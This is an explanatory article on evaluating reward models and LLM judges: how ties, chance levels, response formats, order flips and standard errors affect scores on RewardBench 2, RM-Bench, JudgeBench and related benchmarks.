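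Lail and Markham count every tie as wrong, although Malik and colleagues' official rule gives partial credit for ties in the same kind of ratings. This makes the gain from averaging look larger than it would under the official rule. If every tie were between two responses, one of them correct, partial credit would raise the score with one rating to 81.9% and the score with eight to 83.8%. The gain from averaging would shrink from almost ten points to about two. Some ties probably involve more responses or leave out the correct one, so the gain under partial credit is likely between those two figures.

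Smaller judges gained more from averaging. Eight ratings raised GPT-5.4 mini by 14.4 points to 79.2%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano by 19.1 points to 71.4%. Three ratings were enough for most of the gain. Compared with a single rating from the full model, eight ratings cost five times as much from the full model but only 1.2 times as much from the mini model.

Averaging estimates the rating a judge would give on average over many attempts. If the provider reveals the probability P(s) of each rating s, a developer can calculate that number directly:

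expected rating = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Suppose a judge rates one response 8 with probability 70% and 9 with probability 30%, and rates another 8 with probability 60% and 9 with probability 40%. The most likely rating is 8 for both, which is a tie, but the expected ratings are 8.3 and 8.4. If a judge writes out its reasoning before the rating, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the expected rating from a single attempt might still be misleading. A 100-point scale is simpler, but it reduces ties only if the judge uses the extra values.

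### When every correct answer should win

For most benchmark items, a tie for the top score means that the judge failed to find the better response. The 102 prompts in the Ties domain each have several correct answers, so a tie between those answers is not a failure. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Seven answers are correct, and a judge has no good reason to prefer "red" to "green". Malik and colleagues wrote these items by hand with some help from AI models.

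The score combines two tests:

- Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
- The margin between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones, meaning the gap between the highest and the lowest of them.

On the natural reading, the margin is the lowest correct score minus the highest incorrect score. Two invented reward models show the difference between the tests:

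| | Red | Blue | Green | Brown (incorrect) | Margin | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second reward model | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Both pass the first test, but only the latter passes the second. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes neither result. The same test therefore works for reward models with very different scales.

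The second test matters for training. A chatbot trained with the first reward model would gain 0.8 by switching from "green" to "red", but only 0.3 by switching from "brown" to "green". Malik and colleagues want training to push the chatbot more strongly towards correct answers than towards one favourite among them. Favouring one correct answer would make the chatbot's answers less varied.

*Discretizing Reward Models* makes the related argument that differences in reward are useful between responses of different quality but harmful between equally good ones. The paper proposes sorting responses into groups and giving every response in a group the same reward. The method decides where one group ends by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the reward varies. The paper first tests this method on the Ties domain.

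A ten-point scale is less of a handicap in the Ties domain than in the others, because a judge can pass both tests by giving every correct answer a 10 and every incorrect one a 3. The two judges with the highest Ties scores on Malik and colleagues' list of leading models, at 90.6% and 90.1%, are generative. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also generative, has the lowest, at 67.2%.

In this domain, generative judges always rate each answer separately, with no choice between the two judging prompts. A copy of the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, explains that this is because a Ties prompt can have more than 20 answers.

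### What a random scorer earns on Ties

Suppose a prompt has k correct and m incorrect answers, and a judge scores them at random with no two scores equal. To pass the first test, the k correct answers must take the top k places. There are C(k + m, k) ways to choose which answers take those places, all equally likely, and only one consists of the correct answers. So

chance of a perfect split = 1 / C(k + m, k)

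With two correct and three incorrect answers, the chance is 1 in C(5, 2) = 10, or 10%. With the seven rainbow colours and seven incorrect answers, it is 1 in C(14, 7) = 3,432, or about 0.03%. With one correct and three incorrect answers, the formula gives the usual 25%.

Random scores pass the second test even less often. If they are evenly distributed over some range, the gaps between neighbouring scores are statistically interchangeable. The margin is one such gap, and the spread of k correct answers is the sum of k − 1 others. Given a perfect split, the chance that the margin is larger than the spread is therefore 1/2^(k−1). With two correct and three incorrect answers, this lowers the chance of passing from 10% to 5%. In the rainbow example, the chance is about one in 220,000.

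Malik and colleagues describe the Ties score as a weighted combination of accuracy and the margin test. If accuracy has weight w and the margin test has the rest, a random scorer's expected score on one prompt is

[w + (1 − w) / 2^(k−1)] / C(k + m, k)

The weights make little difference to the chance level. The spread is never negative, so a judge can pass the margin test only with a perfect split, and a random judge's expected score can't exceed its chance of a perfect split. For a prompt with n answers, at least one correct and one incorrect, that chance is at most 1/n. The constant scorer gets 0%, since it never puts a correct answer above an incorrect one.

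### The chance level of the total score

The 25% that Malik and colleagues give as the random baseline is right for the five domains with four responses. The total is the plain average of six domains, so

chance level of the total = (5 × 25% + T) / 6 = 20.8% + T/6

where T is a random scorer's average on Ties. The constant scorer's T is 0%, so with partial credit it gets 20.8% overall. If every Ties prompt had at least ten answers, T would be at most 10% and the total at most 22.5%.

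Lowering the chance level from 25% to 20.8% hardly matters for strong judges. Claude Opus 4 has a total of 76.5%, and its chance-corrected score rises only from 0.69 to 0.70. The change can affect how a weak judge's score is interpreted. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models as controls, using preference pairs with the labels swapped. One of them scored 21.9%, which looks worse than guessing if chance is 25%. It scored 50.7% on RM-Bench and between 50.9% and 54.2% on the first RewardBench and the two parts of PPE. These scores are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its 21.9% is probably also close to chance. Another control scored 6.1%, which is low enough to show a real preference for incorrect answers.

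### Scores that leave Ties out

Some researchers drop Ties because it has its own scoring rule. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the other 1,763 prompts. It has a language model write reusable judging instructions from 100 example prompts per domain, then tests them on the remaining 1,263. Its average weights the five domains equally, so its chance level is 25%. Lail and Markham also drop Ties, but the confidence interval on their overall accuracy fits an average over all 1,753 prompts they used. Such an average gives Precise Instruction Following, the hardest domain, a weight of only 9%, compared with 17% in the official total and 20% in *Beyond Rubrics*.

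The next table recalculates four totals from the domain scores that Malik and colleagues published.

| Judge | Official total | Without Ties, domains weighted equally | Without Ties, prompts weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4% | 77.0% | 81.4% |

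Leaving out Ties puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of Claude Opus 4. Weighting prompts equally raises all four scores by several points, because the large domains are mostly the easier ones.

These differences can make a score look like a record when it isn't. Lail and Markham's best result, 85.8% from a small model with a criterion and eight ratings per response, is above the Skywork model's official 84.1% but below the comparable Skywork score of 89.2%. The strict treatment of ties may account for a small part of that gap. Yue and colleagues report 86.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with their instructions, up from 68.3% without them. The most comparable Skywork figure is 84.7%, so the lead is about two points. DeepSeek also had instructions based on 100 labelled examples from each domain of the same benchmark, which an off-the-shelf reward model doesn't have.

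*Auto-Rubric* (2025), which gives judges written scoring criteria, keeps the Ties prompts but seems to score them differently. It reports that Qwen3-32B rose from 56.86% to 82.35% on Ties and from 75.55% to 82.27% overall. The Ties figures correspond to exactly 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, which suggests plain accuracy instead of the weighted score. The overall figures match an average over all prompts. If the six domains were weighted equally, the overall score would have risen from 70.9% to 79.4%, a gain of 8.5 points instead of 6.7, and Ties would account for half of the gain instead of about a fifth.

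In the evaluator from ModelScope, a platform for sharing AI models, the judge picks a single best response. If any correct answer counts on a Ties prompt with k correct and m incorrect answers, a random pick succeeds with probability k/(k + m). With seven of each, that is 50%, while a random ranking places every correct answer above every incorrect one only 0.03% of the time. The evaluator's Ties scores therefore can't be compared with official ones.

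ModelScope's published results also show the effect of missing verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 74.07% on Ties, the second-best of four models, but only 1,817 of its 1,865 verdicts across all domains were valid. Its percentages in the other five domains are consistent with every prompt being counted, so all 48 missing verdicts must come from Ties. Its Ties score is therefore based on 54 valid verdicts, of which 40 were correct. If the missing verdicts counted as wrong, the score would be 39.2%, the lowest of the four.

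## Do the same judges lead when the format changes?

Very good judges rank near the top of almost every benchmark and very bad ones near the bottom, but the order in between can change a lot. Published scores alone rarely show why, because two benchmarks usually differ in their prompts, responses and labels as well as in their format. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that run the same judges on several benchmarks, or on the same responses in more than one format.

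### Seventeen reward models on five benchmarks

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, the first RewardBench, and both parts of PPE, one for correctness and one for agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Most started from versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model, and three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows seven of the 17, numbered as in the paper, with scores in percent.

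| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 |
| 9 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 41.4 | 56.4 | 62.2 | 54.5 | 67.9 |
| 11 | 22.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 21.9 |
| 13 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 88.9 |

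Models 10, 11 and 12 are the deliberately bad controls, trained on swapped labels. Suppose the researchers swap a share q of the labels, and the correct order of each pair is otherwise clear. If the reward model gives the better response a lead of d, its average training loss is

(1 − q) · log(1 + exp(−d)) + q · log(1 + exp(d))

This is smallest at d = log((1 − q)/q). With 10% of the labels swapped, the best lead for the better response is still about 2.2 points. With half swapped, it is zero, so the reward model learns no preference. With more than half swapped, the model learns to prefer the worse response.

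Model 12 looks like the result of swapping every label. It shares its starting model, dataset and training settings with model 4. Subtracting model 4's four pairwise scores from 100 gives 33.1, 36.5, 39.2 and 21.2, and model 12 scored 33.1, 36.2, 40.0 and 21.9. On RewardBench 2, however, model 4 scored 60.0% and model 12 scored 6.1% rather than 40%, because a reversed reward model picks the correct response only when the original would have ranked it last of four. The signal-detection formula for sets of four predicts a score of about 5% for the reversed model.

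Model 11's near-chance scores are what one would expect if about half its labels were wrong, but the paper doesn't report the share of wrong labels for any of the three models.

So all five benchmarks can detect a reward model that has learned nothing or the opposite of what it should. That is useful, but developers usually need to choose between reward models that are all reasonably good.

### The correlations without the bad models

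Across the 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between RewardBench 2 and the other benchmarks, where 1 means the scores lie on a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. These correlations are high partly because of the three bad models. Model 12 scores so far below the others on every benchmark that a line through it and the main group fits well, regardless of how the scores within that group are related.

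The next table shows the correlations recalculated from the published scores, first without the three bad models and then for models 1 to 9 only. Those nine are the most uniform group because they all come from the Tulu family and were trained at least partly on Tulu's preference data.

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 (published) | Without the three bad models | Models 1 to 9 | Range of the nine on that benchmark |
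|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.7 points |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 3.2 points |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 4.1 points |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 4.0 points |

The three benchmarks that score correctness still agree fairly well with RewardBench 2. The correlation with human preference falls by about half, and without model 9, which is last on both benchmarks, it would be −0.16. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, but there is little sign here that reward models with better scores on RewardBench 2 agree more closely with human voters.

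The difference is clearest for model 10, which scores 27 points below model 1 on RewardBench 2 but slightly above it on human preference. Chatbot Arena voters may reward tone, length or presentation, and a reward model can apparently lose much of its ability to find errors while keeping much of its ability to judge those qualities.

The top model also changes from one benchmark to another. Of the nine, model 1 ranks first on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench and ties for first on PPE's correctness part. Model 2 leads on the first RewardBench, and model 4 leads on human preference.

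### Why the scores spread out more on RewardBench 2

The nine reward models span 18.7 points on RewardBench 2 but only 3.2 on RM-Bench. Part of the difference comes from the number of responses being compared. In the signal-detection model, moving from pairs to sets of four widens the gap between two middling or good judges by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.7. The spread on RewardBench 2 is 1.9 times the spread on the first RewardBench, so the format could explain most of that difference. It is almost 6 times the spread on RM-Bench, which is far too large for the format alone to explain.

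The Ties domain also adds to the spread. Model 1 scores 62.8% on Ties and model 9 scores 31.1%, but they would still be about 16 points apart overall without it. RM-Bench's average combines easy and hard accuracy, so a change in a reward model's preference for elaborate style largely cancels out, and two reward models with quite different style preferences can have almost the same average.

### How much of the 20-point drop comes from the format?

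Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, and they present this as evidence that the new benchmark is harder. But random guessing also scores about 25 points lower when choosing among four responses than between two, so scores would drop even if the questions were equally difficult.

Model 1's score falls 15 points, from 83.7% on pairs to 68.5% on sets of four, but part of this drop comes from the lower chance level. After correcting for chance, the scores are (83.7 − 50)/50 = 0.67 and (68.5 − 25)/75 = 0.58, a drop of 9 points on a scale of 100. Even the corrected drop overstates the change in difficulty, because a judge of constant skill gets a lower chance-corrected score on sets of four than on pairs.

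A better comparison uses the signal-detection formula to convert the pairwise score into the score expected with four responses. The last two rows use scores that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports for older reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected with four responses of the same difficulty | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 83.7% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| Model 13 | 88.9% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
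| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 86.7% | 75.3% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 95.0% | 88.2% | 72.5% |

For model 1, the change in format is enough to explain the whole drop. For the LDL model, it explains about 7 of 22.5 points, leaving almost 16 for other causes. The expected scores are rough because they are calculated as if each benchmark had a single kind of question, although both average several domains and RewardBench 2 includes Ties. If a reward model's accuracy varies a lot between domains, its expected score should be somewhat higher than the table shows, which would leave more of the drop unexplained.

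The unexplained part is largest for the reward models with the highest scores on the first RewardBench. Their developers may have chosen data and designs that did well on that benchmark in particular. Malik and colleagues suspect something like this, because the two benchmarks' scores agree less closely for outside reward models than for their own. Alternatively, the wrong responses in RewardBench 2 may be harder to detect, and the older pairs may have exposed few of the top models' weaknesses. RewardBench 2 changed the prompts, responses, domains and labels at the same time, so the published totals can't separate these explanations.

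Anyone with the saved rewards from RewardBench 2 could isolate the effect of the format without running the reward models again. They would discard two of the three incorrect responses at random from each set of four, then score the same models on the remaining pairs. Any difference from the four-response results would come from the number of responses alone.

### Twenty-one generative judges on three benchmarks

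In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general-purpose language models as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used JudgeBench's 350 pairs, 2,981 pairs from the first RewardBench, and 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, an older set of open-ended conversations on which experts could prefer either response or declare a tie. For the main results, each judge gave one verdict per pair. The researchers turned off or limited the judges' extended reasoning where they could, so the scores may understate what some of these models can do.

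They rank the judges by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between judge and labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The formula has the same form as the chance-corrected score, but p_e is calculated from how often each answer appears in the judge's choices and in the labels. If the labels are half A and half B, and the judge picks each equally often, p_e is 0.5, and an accuracy of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80.

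When chance is calculated this way, kappa is 0 even for an excellent judge if the correct response is always in the same position. If every label is A, for example, a judge's accuracy is the share of verdicts in which it names A, and p_e is the same number. The usual way of loading RewardBench for generative judges creates this problem by putting every chosen response first. Norman and colleagues avoided it by randomising the positions.

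#### What "kappa deflation" measures

Their most prominent finding is that accuracy exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench for every judge. They call the gap kappa deflation and attribute it to agreement by chance. A little algebra gives the gap that chance alone would produce:

accuracy − κ = p_e · (1 − accuracy) / (1 − p_e)

The expected gap equals the judge's error rate for a balanced choice between two responses, and half the error rate for three equally common answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an accuracy of 84.9% on MT-Bench. With the one-third chance level that Norman and colleagues give, its gap should be 7.5 points, but the published gap is 33.8 points.

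The 34-point gap between accuracy and kappa probably arises partly because accuracy leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67.4% agreement over all items. So about half of the gap comes from including ties, and the other half from correcting for chance. The gap is still a good reason to check how a benchmark treats ties, but it doesn't show that a third of these judges' apparent skill is luck.

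#### How the ranks change

Kappa puts the 21 judges in quite different orders on the three benchmarks. These are some of the steadiest judges and some of those that move most:

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
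| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Llama 3.3 70B moves the most, falling 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14. According to the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both rank in the top three on all three benchmarks, but in its table only Gemini does.

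The judges' rankings differ most on MT-Bench. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them. JudgeBench and RewardBench mostly test whether a judge picks the response that is correct or otherwise clearly better, while MT-Bench tests whether it picks the one experts preferred. For the 17 reward models, the human-preference benchmark also produced the ranking that differed from the others.

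MT-Bench also separates the judges poorly. All 21 have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks ten places above Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench with a kappa only 0.03 higher. On JudgeBench, Haiku's kappa is 0.37 higher than Llama's.

Each judge gave one verdict per pair on all three benchmarks, so these shifts reflect differences in questions and labels more than in scoring formats. The same paper's data on order flips provide more direct evidence about format.

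#### Order flips on harder pairs

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the judges evaluate each MT-Bench and JudgeBench pair in both orders, repeating every evaluation three to five times. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
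| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |

For ten of the 17, the rate grew by at least half. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead became steadier, and GPT-5.4 and Minimax M2.7 improved slightly. A plausible reason is that JudgeBench is hard only for judges that can't find the error, since finding it gives a firm basis for a verdict. Two good MT-Bench answers may differ so little that even a strong judge has trouble choosing between them.

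Repeating a question with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal a judge's sensitivity to response order. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when given the same MT-Bench prompt again, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it changed its preference on 18.9% of pairs when the responses swapped places.

Because some judges flip much more often than others, requiring a correct verdict in both orders would change the JudgeBench ranking. If a judge names a winner each time, its both-order accuracy is roughly its single-order accuracy minus half its flip rate. GPT-4o-mini leads Llama 3.3 70B in a single order, 67.6% to 66.4%, but would trail it in both orders, about 49% to 54%. GPT-5.4 would move from two points behind Claude Haiku 4.5 to one point ahead. At the top of the ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 would each lose about one point. The both-order figures are estimates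 because the accuracies and flip rates come from different runs, but the questions, responses and judges are the same, and only the scoring rule changes.

### Following individual judges across benchmarks

The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* published scores for their own reward models and many others on seven benchmarks. Five of the judges show how much a choice of benchmark can matter, with all figures in percent:

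| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 63.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 72.1 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 65.3 |

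The Llama-based Skywork model leads in every column, but the order of the other models depends on the benchmark. InternLM2 beats the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model by 4.5 points on RM-Bench and trails it by 19 on RewardBench 2. Its advantage on RM-Bench comes mainly from the hard comparisons, where it scores 62.8% and the 27-billion-parameter model scores 42.1%. On normal comparisons, where style doesn't matter, the two are about two points apart.

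The smallest model in the table, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats the 27-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and human preference. It loses by 14 points on RewardBench 2, and 8 of those points come from Ties, where it scores 34.0% against the larger model's 81.8%. Many uses of a reward model don't require it to treat seven correct answers alike, and a developer might reasonably prefer the smaller model for those uses.

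Across all eight older open reward models in the same comparison, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench is −0.02, whereas Malik and colleagues found 0.96 for their reward models. The eight models are a small, selected group, and all are fairly good, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, a very high correlation among closely related reward models evidently doesn't carry over to reward models from different developers.

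*Skywork-Reward-V2* surveyed 31 leading open reward models and similarly found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably raise scores on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high rankings are not 20 independent results.

Even within one benchmark, the leader can depend on how the scores are averaged. On JudgeBench, the Skywork developers give the four subject areas equal weight, which puts OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort (86.2%) ahead of their best reward model (83.4%). JudgeBench's own totals give every pair equal weight, which puts the reward model ahead, 81.7% to 80.9%, because it is better on knowledge questions, the largest group. o3-mini is also at a disadvantage because it has to judge each pair in both orders.

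Two other papers test known judges in formats that require more than picking a single winner. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a judge can rank several responses by how well they follow instructions. It scores the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is based on the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.133, and the 70-billion-parameter reward model that accompanied RewardBench 2 scores 0.124. If there are no ties, those scores correspond to about 57% and 56% of pairs in the right order. On RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following, the same two models score 66.3% and 41.9%, equivalent to pairwise accuracies of about 83% and 66%. The Skywork model's clear lead there almost disappears on IF-RewardBench, although the two tests differ in their prompts and kinds of instruction as well as their format.

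By contrast, *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports scores for three judges that rank in the same order on *RMB*'s pairs and lists. Con-J-Qwen2-7B scores 84.8% on pairs and 74.2% on lists, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B scores 78.8% and 66.5%, and CompassJudger-1-7B scores 47.4% and 29.0%. But CompassJudger-1-7B is the most accurate of the three on JudgerBenchV2, so its below-chance score on *RMB* pairs could reflect unusable answers rather than poor judgment.

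### The same responses in two formats

When results change between benchmarks, there is always some doubt about the cause. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this doubt by giving 21 judges the same 100 pairs of conversations in two formats. One conversation in each pair contained a deliberate flaw, such as contradicting an earlier answer or refusing to answer a question that the source document covered. In one format, the judge saw both conversations and chose the better one. In the other, it rated each conversation separately from 1 to 10, and the higher-rated one counted as its choice, with half credit for ties.

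The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 and a Kendall correlation of 0.66. The Kendall figure means that about 83% of pairs of judges were in the same order in both rankings.

With only 100 conversation pairs, some changes in rank would happen by luck, but another experiment in the same paper suggests that luck isn't the main cause. Tang and colleagues kept the pairwise format but used 107 pairs from a new set of conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5. Each of those two models did much better at judging conversations it had written. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh on the new set, and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. So for most judges, changing the format reordered the ranking more than replacing the conversations did.

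Ties explain part of the accuracy that judges lose when they rate responses separately instead of comparing them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both ways. It could rate responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 3,662 pairs, it gave both responses the same rating even though one had a higher reference score. When it compared those pairs directly, with ties still allowed, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%.

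How often a judge gives two responses the same rating may depend more on the rating scale than on the judge. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) reports this for three judges that always gave their most likely answer, and recommends a five-point or 100-point scale over a yes-or-no verdict. It also warns against comparing formats with tau-b, the version of Kendall's correlation that adjusts for ties. Suppose a judge ties on eight of ten pairs and is right on the other two. Its simple Kendall correlation is 2/10 = 0.20, but its tau-b is 2/√(10 × 2) = 0.45. Tau-b therefore makes a format that produces many ties look much more useful for picking a response than it is.

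Direct comparison has its own drawback when a judge sees little difference between two responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's ratings of two responses differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the responses directly, and on many questions with almost equal ratings, the winner changed between attempts. Reference scores confirmed most of GPT-5's direct verdicts, so those verdicts were informative. Without such a check, a pairwise verdict can make a negligible preference look like a clear win.

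## How large must a gap be before it is more than luck?

Many gaps between judges are only a few points, and a gap that small can arise because the benchmark happens to contain a few more items that suit one judge. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a judge's score is an estimate of how it would do on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value.

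### The error in a single score

If every item counts as right or wrong and the items are independent, a score p on n items has

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Over many draws of questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the judge's true score.

| Benchmark | Items | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
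|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, all pairs | 350 | 50% | 2.7 points | 44.8–55.2% |
| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | 50% | 7.7 points | 34.9–65.1% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 25% | 3.4 points | 18.3–31.7% |

The test of a score against chance subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the difference by the standard error at that level. Pure guessing would produce a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.29% on JudgeBench, which is 4.6 standard errors above the chance level of 50%.

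Whether a score beats chance also depends on which guesser sets the chance level. A both-order score of 40% on 350 pairs is 3.7 standard errors below the consistent guesser's 50% but 6.5 above the coin flip's 25%. More pairs at the same score would only widen both gaps, measured in standard errors.

The 42 coding pairs are too few to support firm conclusions. A reward model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 50% or lower on them about one time in eight. GPT-4o got five more pairs right than each of the four reward models that scored 50.00%. That is a lead of 12 points, with a standard error of about 11 points.

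The four identical scores would also be unlikely if the models were guessing independently. A coin flipper gets exactly 21 of 42 right only 12% of the time, and at least four of five independent coin flippers would get that score about once in a thousand tries. But the four reward models come from two developers, and Tan and colleagues note that the models they tested probably had similar training data. If the four made nearly the same choices, their matching scores would be much less surprising.

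The formula breaks down for scores near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort got all 42 coding pairs right, which gives a standard error of zero. A judge with a true accuracy of 93% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, so the data don't rule out a few errors per hundred.

A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws items from the benchmark at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small samples. In simulations with right-or-wrong scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true value 63% of the time with 15 items, 83% with 50 and 89% with 100. On real evaluation data, the figure reached about 95% with 80 items.

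An overall score can be less precise than you would expect from the number of items. RewardBench 2 weights its domains equally, so the small domains contribute most of the error in the total. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the standard error of the total is about 1.1 points. Roughly two thirds of the variance (the squared standard error) comes from Ties and Precise Instruction Following, which together have only 14% of the prompts. The model's two-point lead over LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, if the errors in the two scores are unrelated.

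Some of the error in a generative judge's score comes from randomness in its answers. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluation results, notes that a model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this error, but not the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two runs removes a third of the variance of a single run, and averaging more runs can remove at most two thirds.

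Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's answers repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce error. A judge that would pick the correct response on an item 60% of the time now always picks it, and one that would pick it 40% of the time never does. Scores on individual items become more extreme, so the overall score depends more on which items are in the benchmark.

### Nine comparisons from one prompt

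RM-Bench has 11,943 comparisons, but they are not independent. The nine comparisons for each prompt reuse the same six responses, and a reward model that misses the error in one version of the incorrect response will often miss it in the others. The standard error of a 50% score is therefore probably larger than the 0.46 points it would be if the comparisons were independent.

If all nine results for a prompt were always the same, RM-Bench would in effect have 1,327 items, and the standard error would be 1.37 points, three times what it would be if the results were independent. Even a reward model that gives random scores has a standard error between these two, at 0.70 points, because each response's score is used in three comparisons.

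Clustered standard errors take account of these links. When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, the calculation is simple: average the nine results for each prompt, then treat the 1,327 averages as the data. If mᵢ is the average for prompt i, m is the overall average and C is the number of prompts, then

clustered standard error = √(Σ(mᵢ − m)²) / C

RM-Bench's official average weights its four domains equally, so this calculation has to be done for each domain before the results are combined. On code, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has a hard accuracy of 30.7%, based on three comparisons for each of 228 prompts. The standard error is 1.8 points if the three comparisons for a prompt are independent and 3.1 if they always have the same outcome, so the score is far below 50% in either case.

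The bootstrap can also handle clusters if it draws whole prompts and keeps each prompt's nine comparisons together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for questions with several paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

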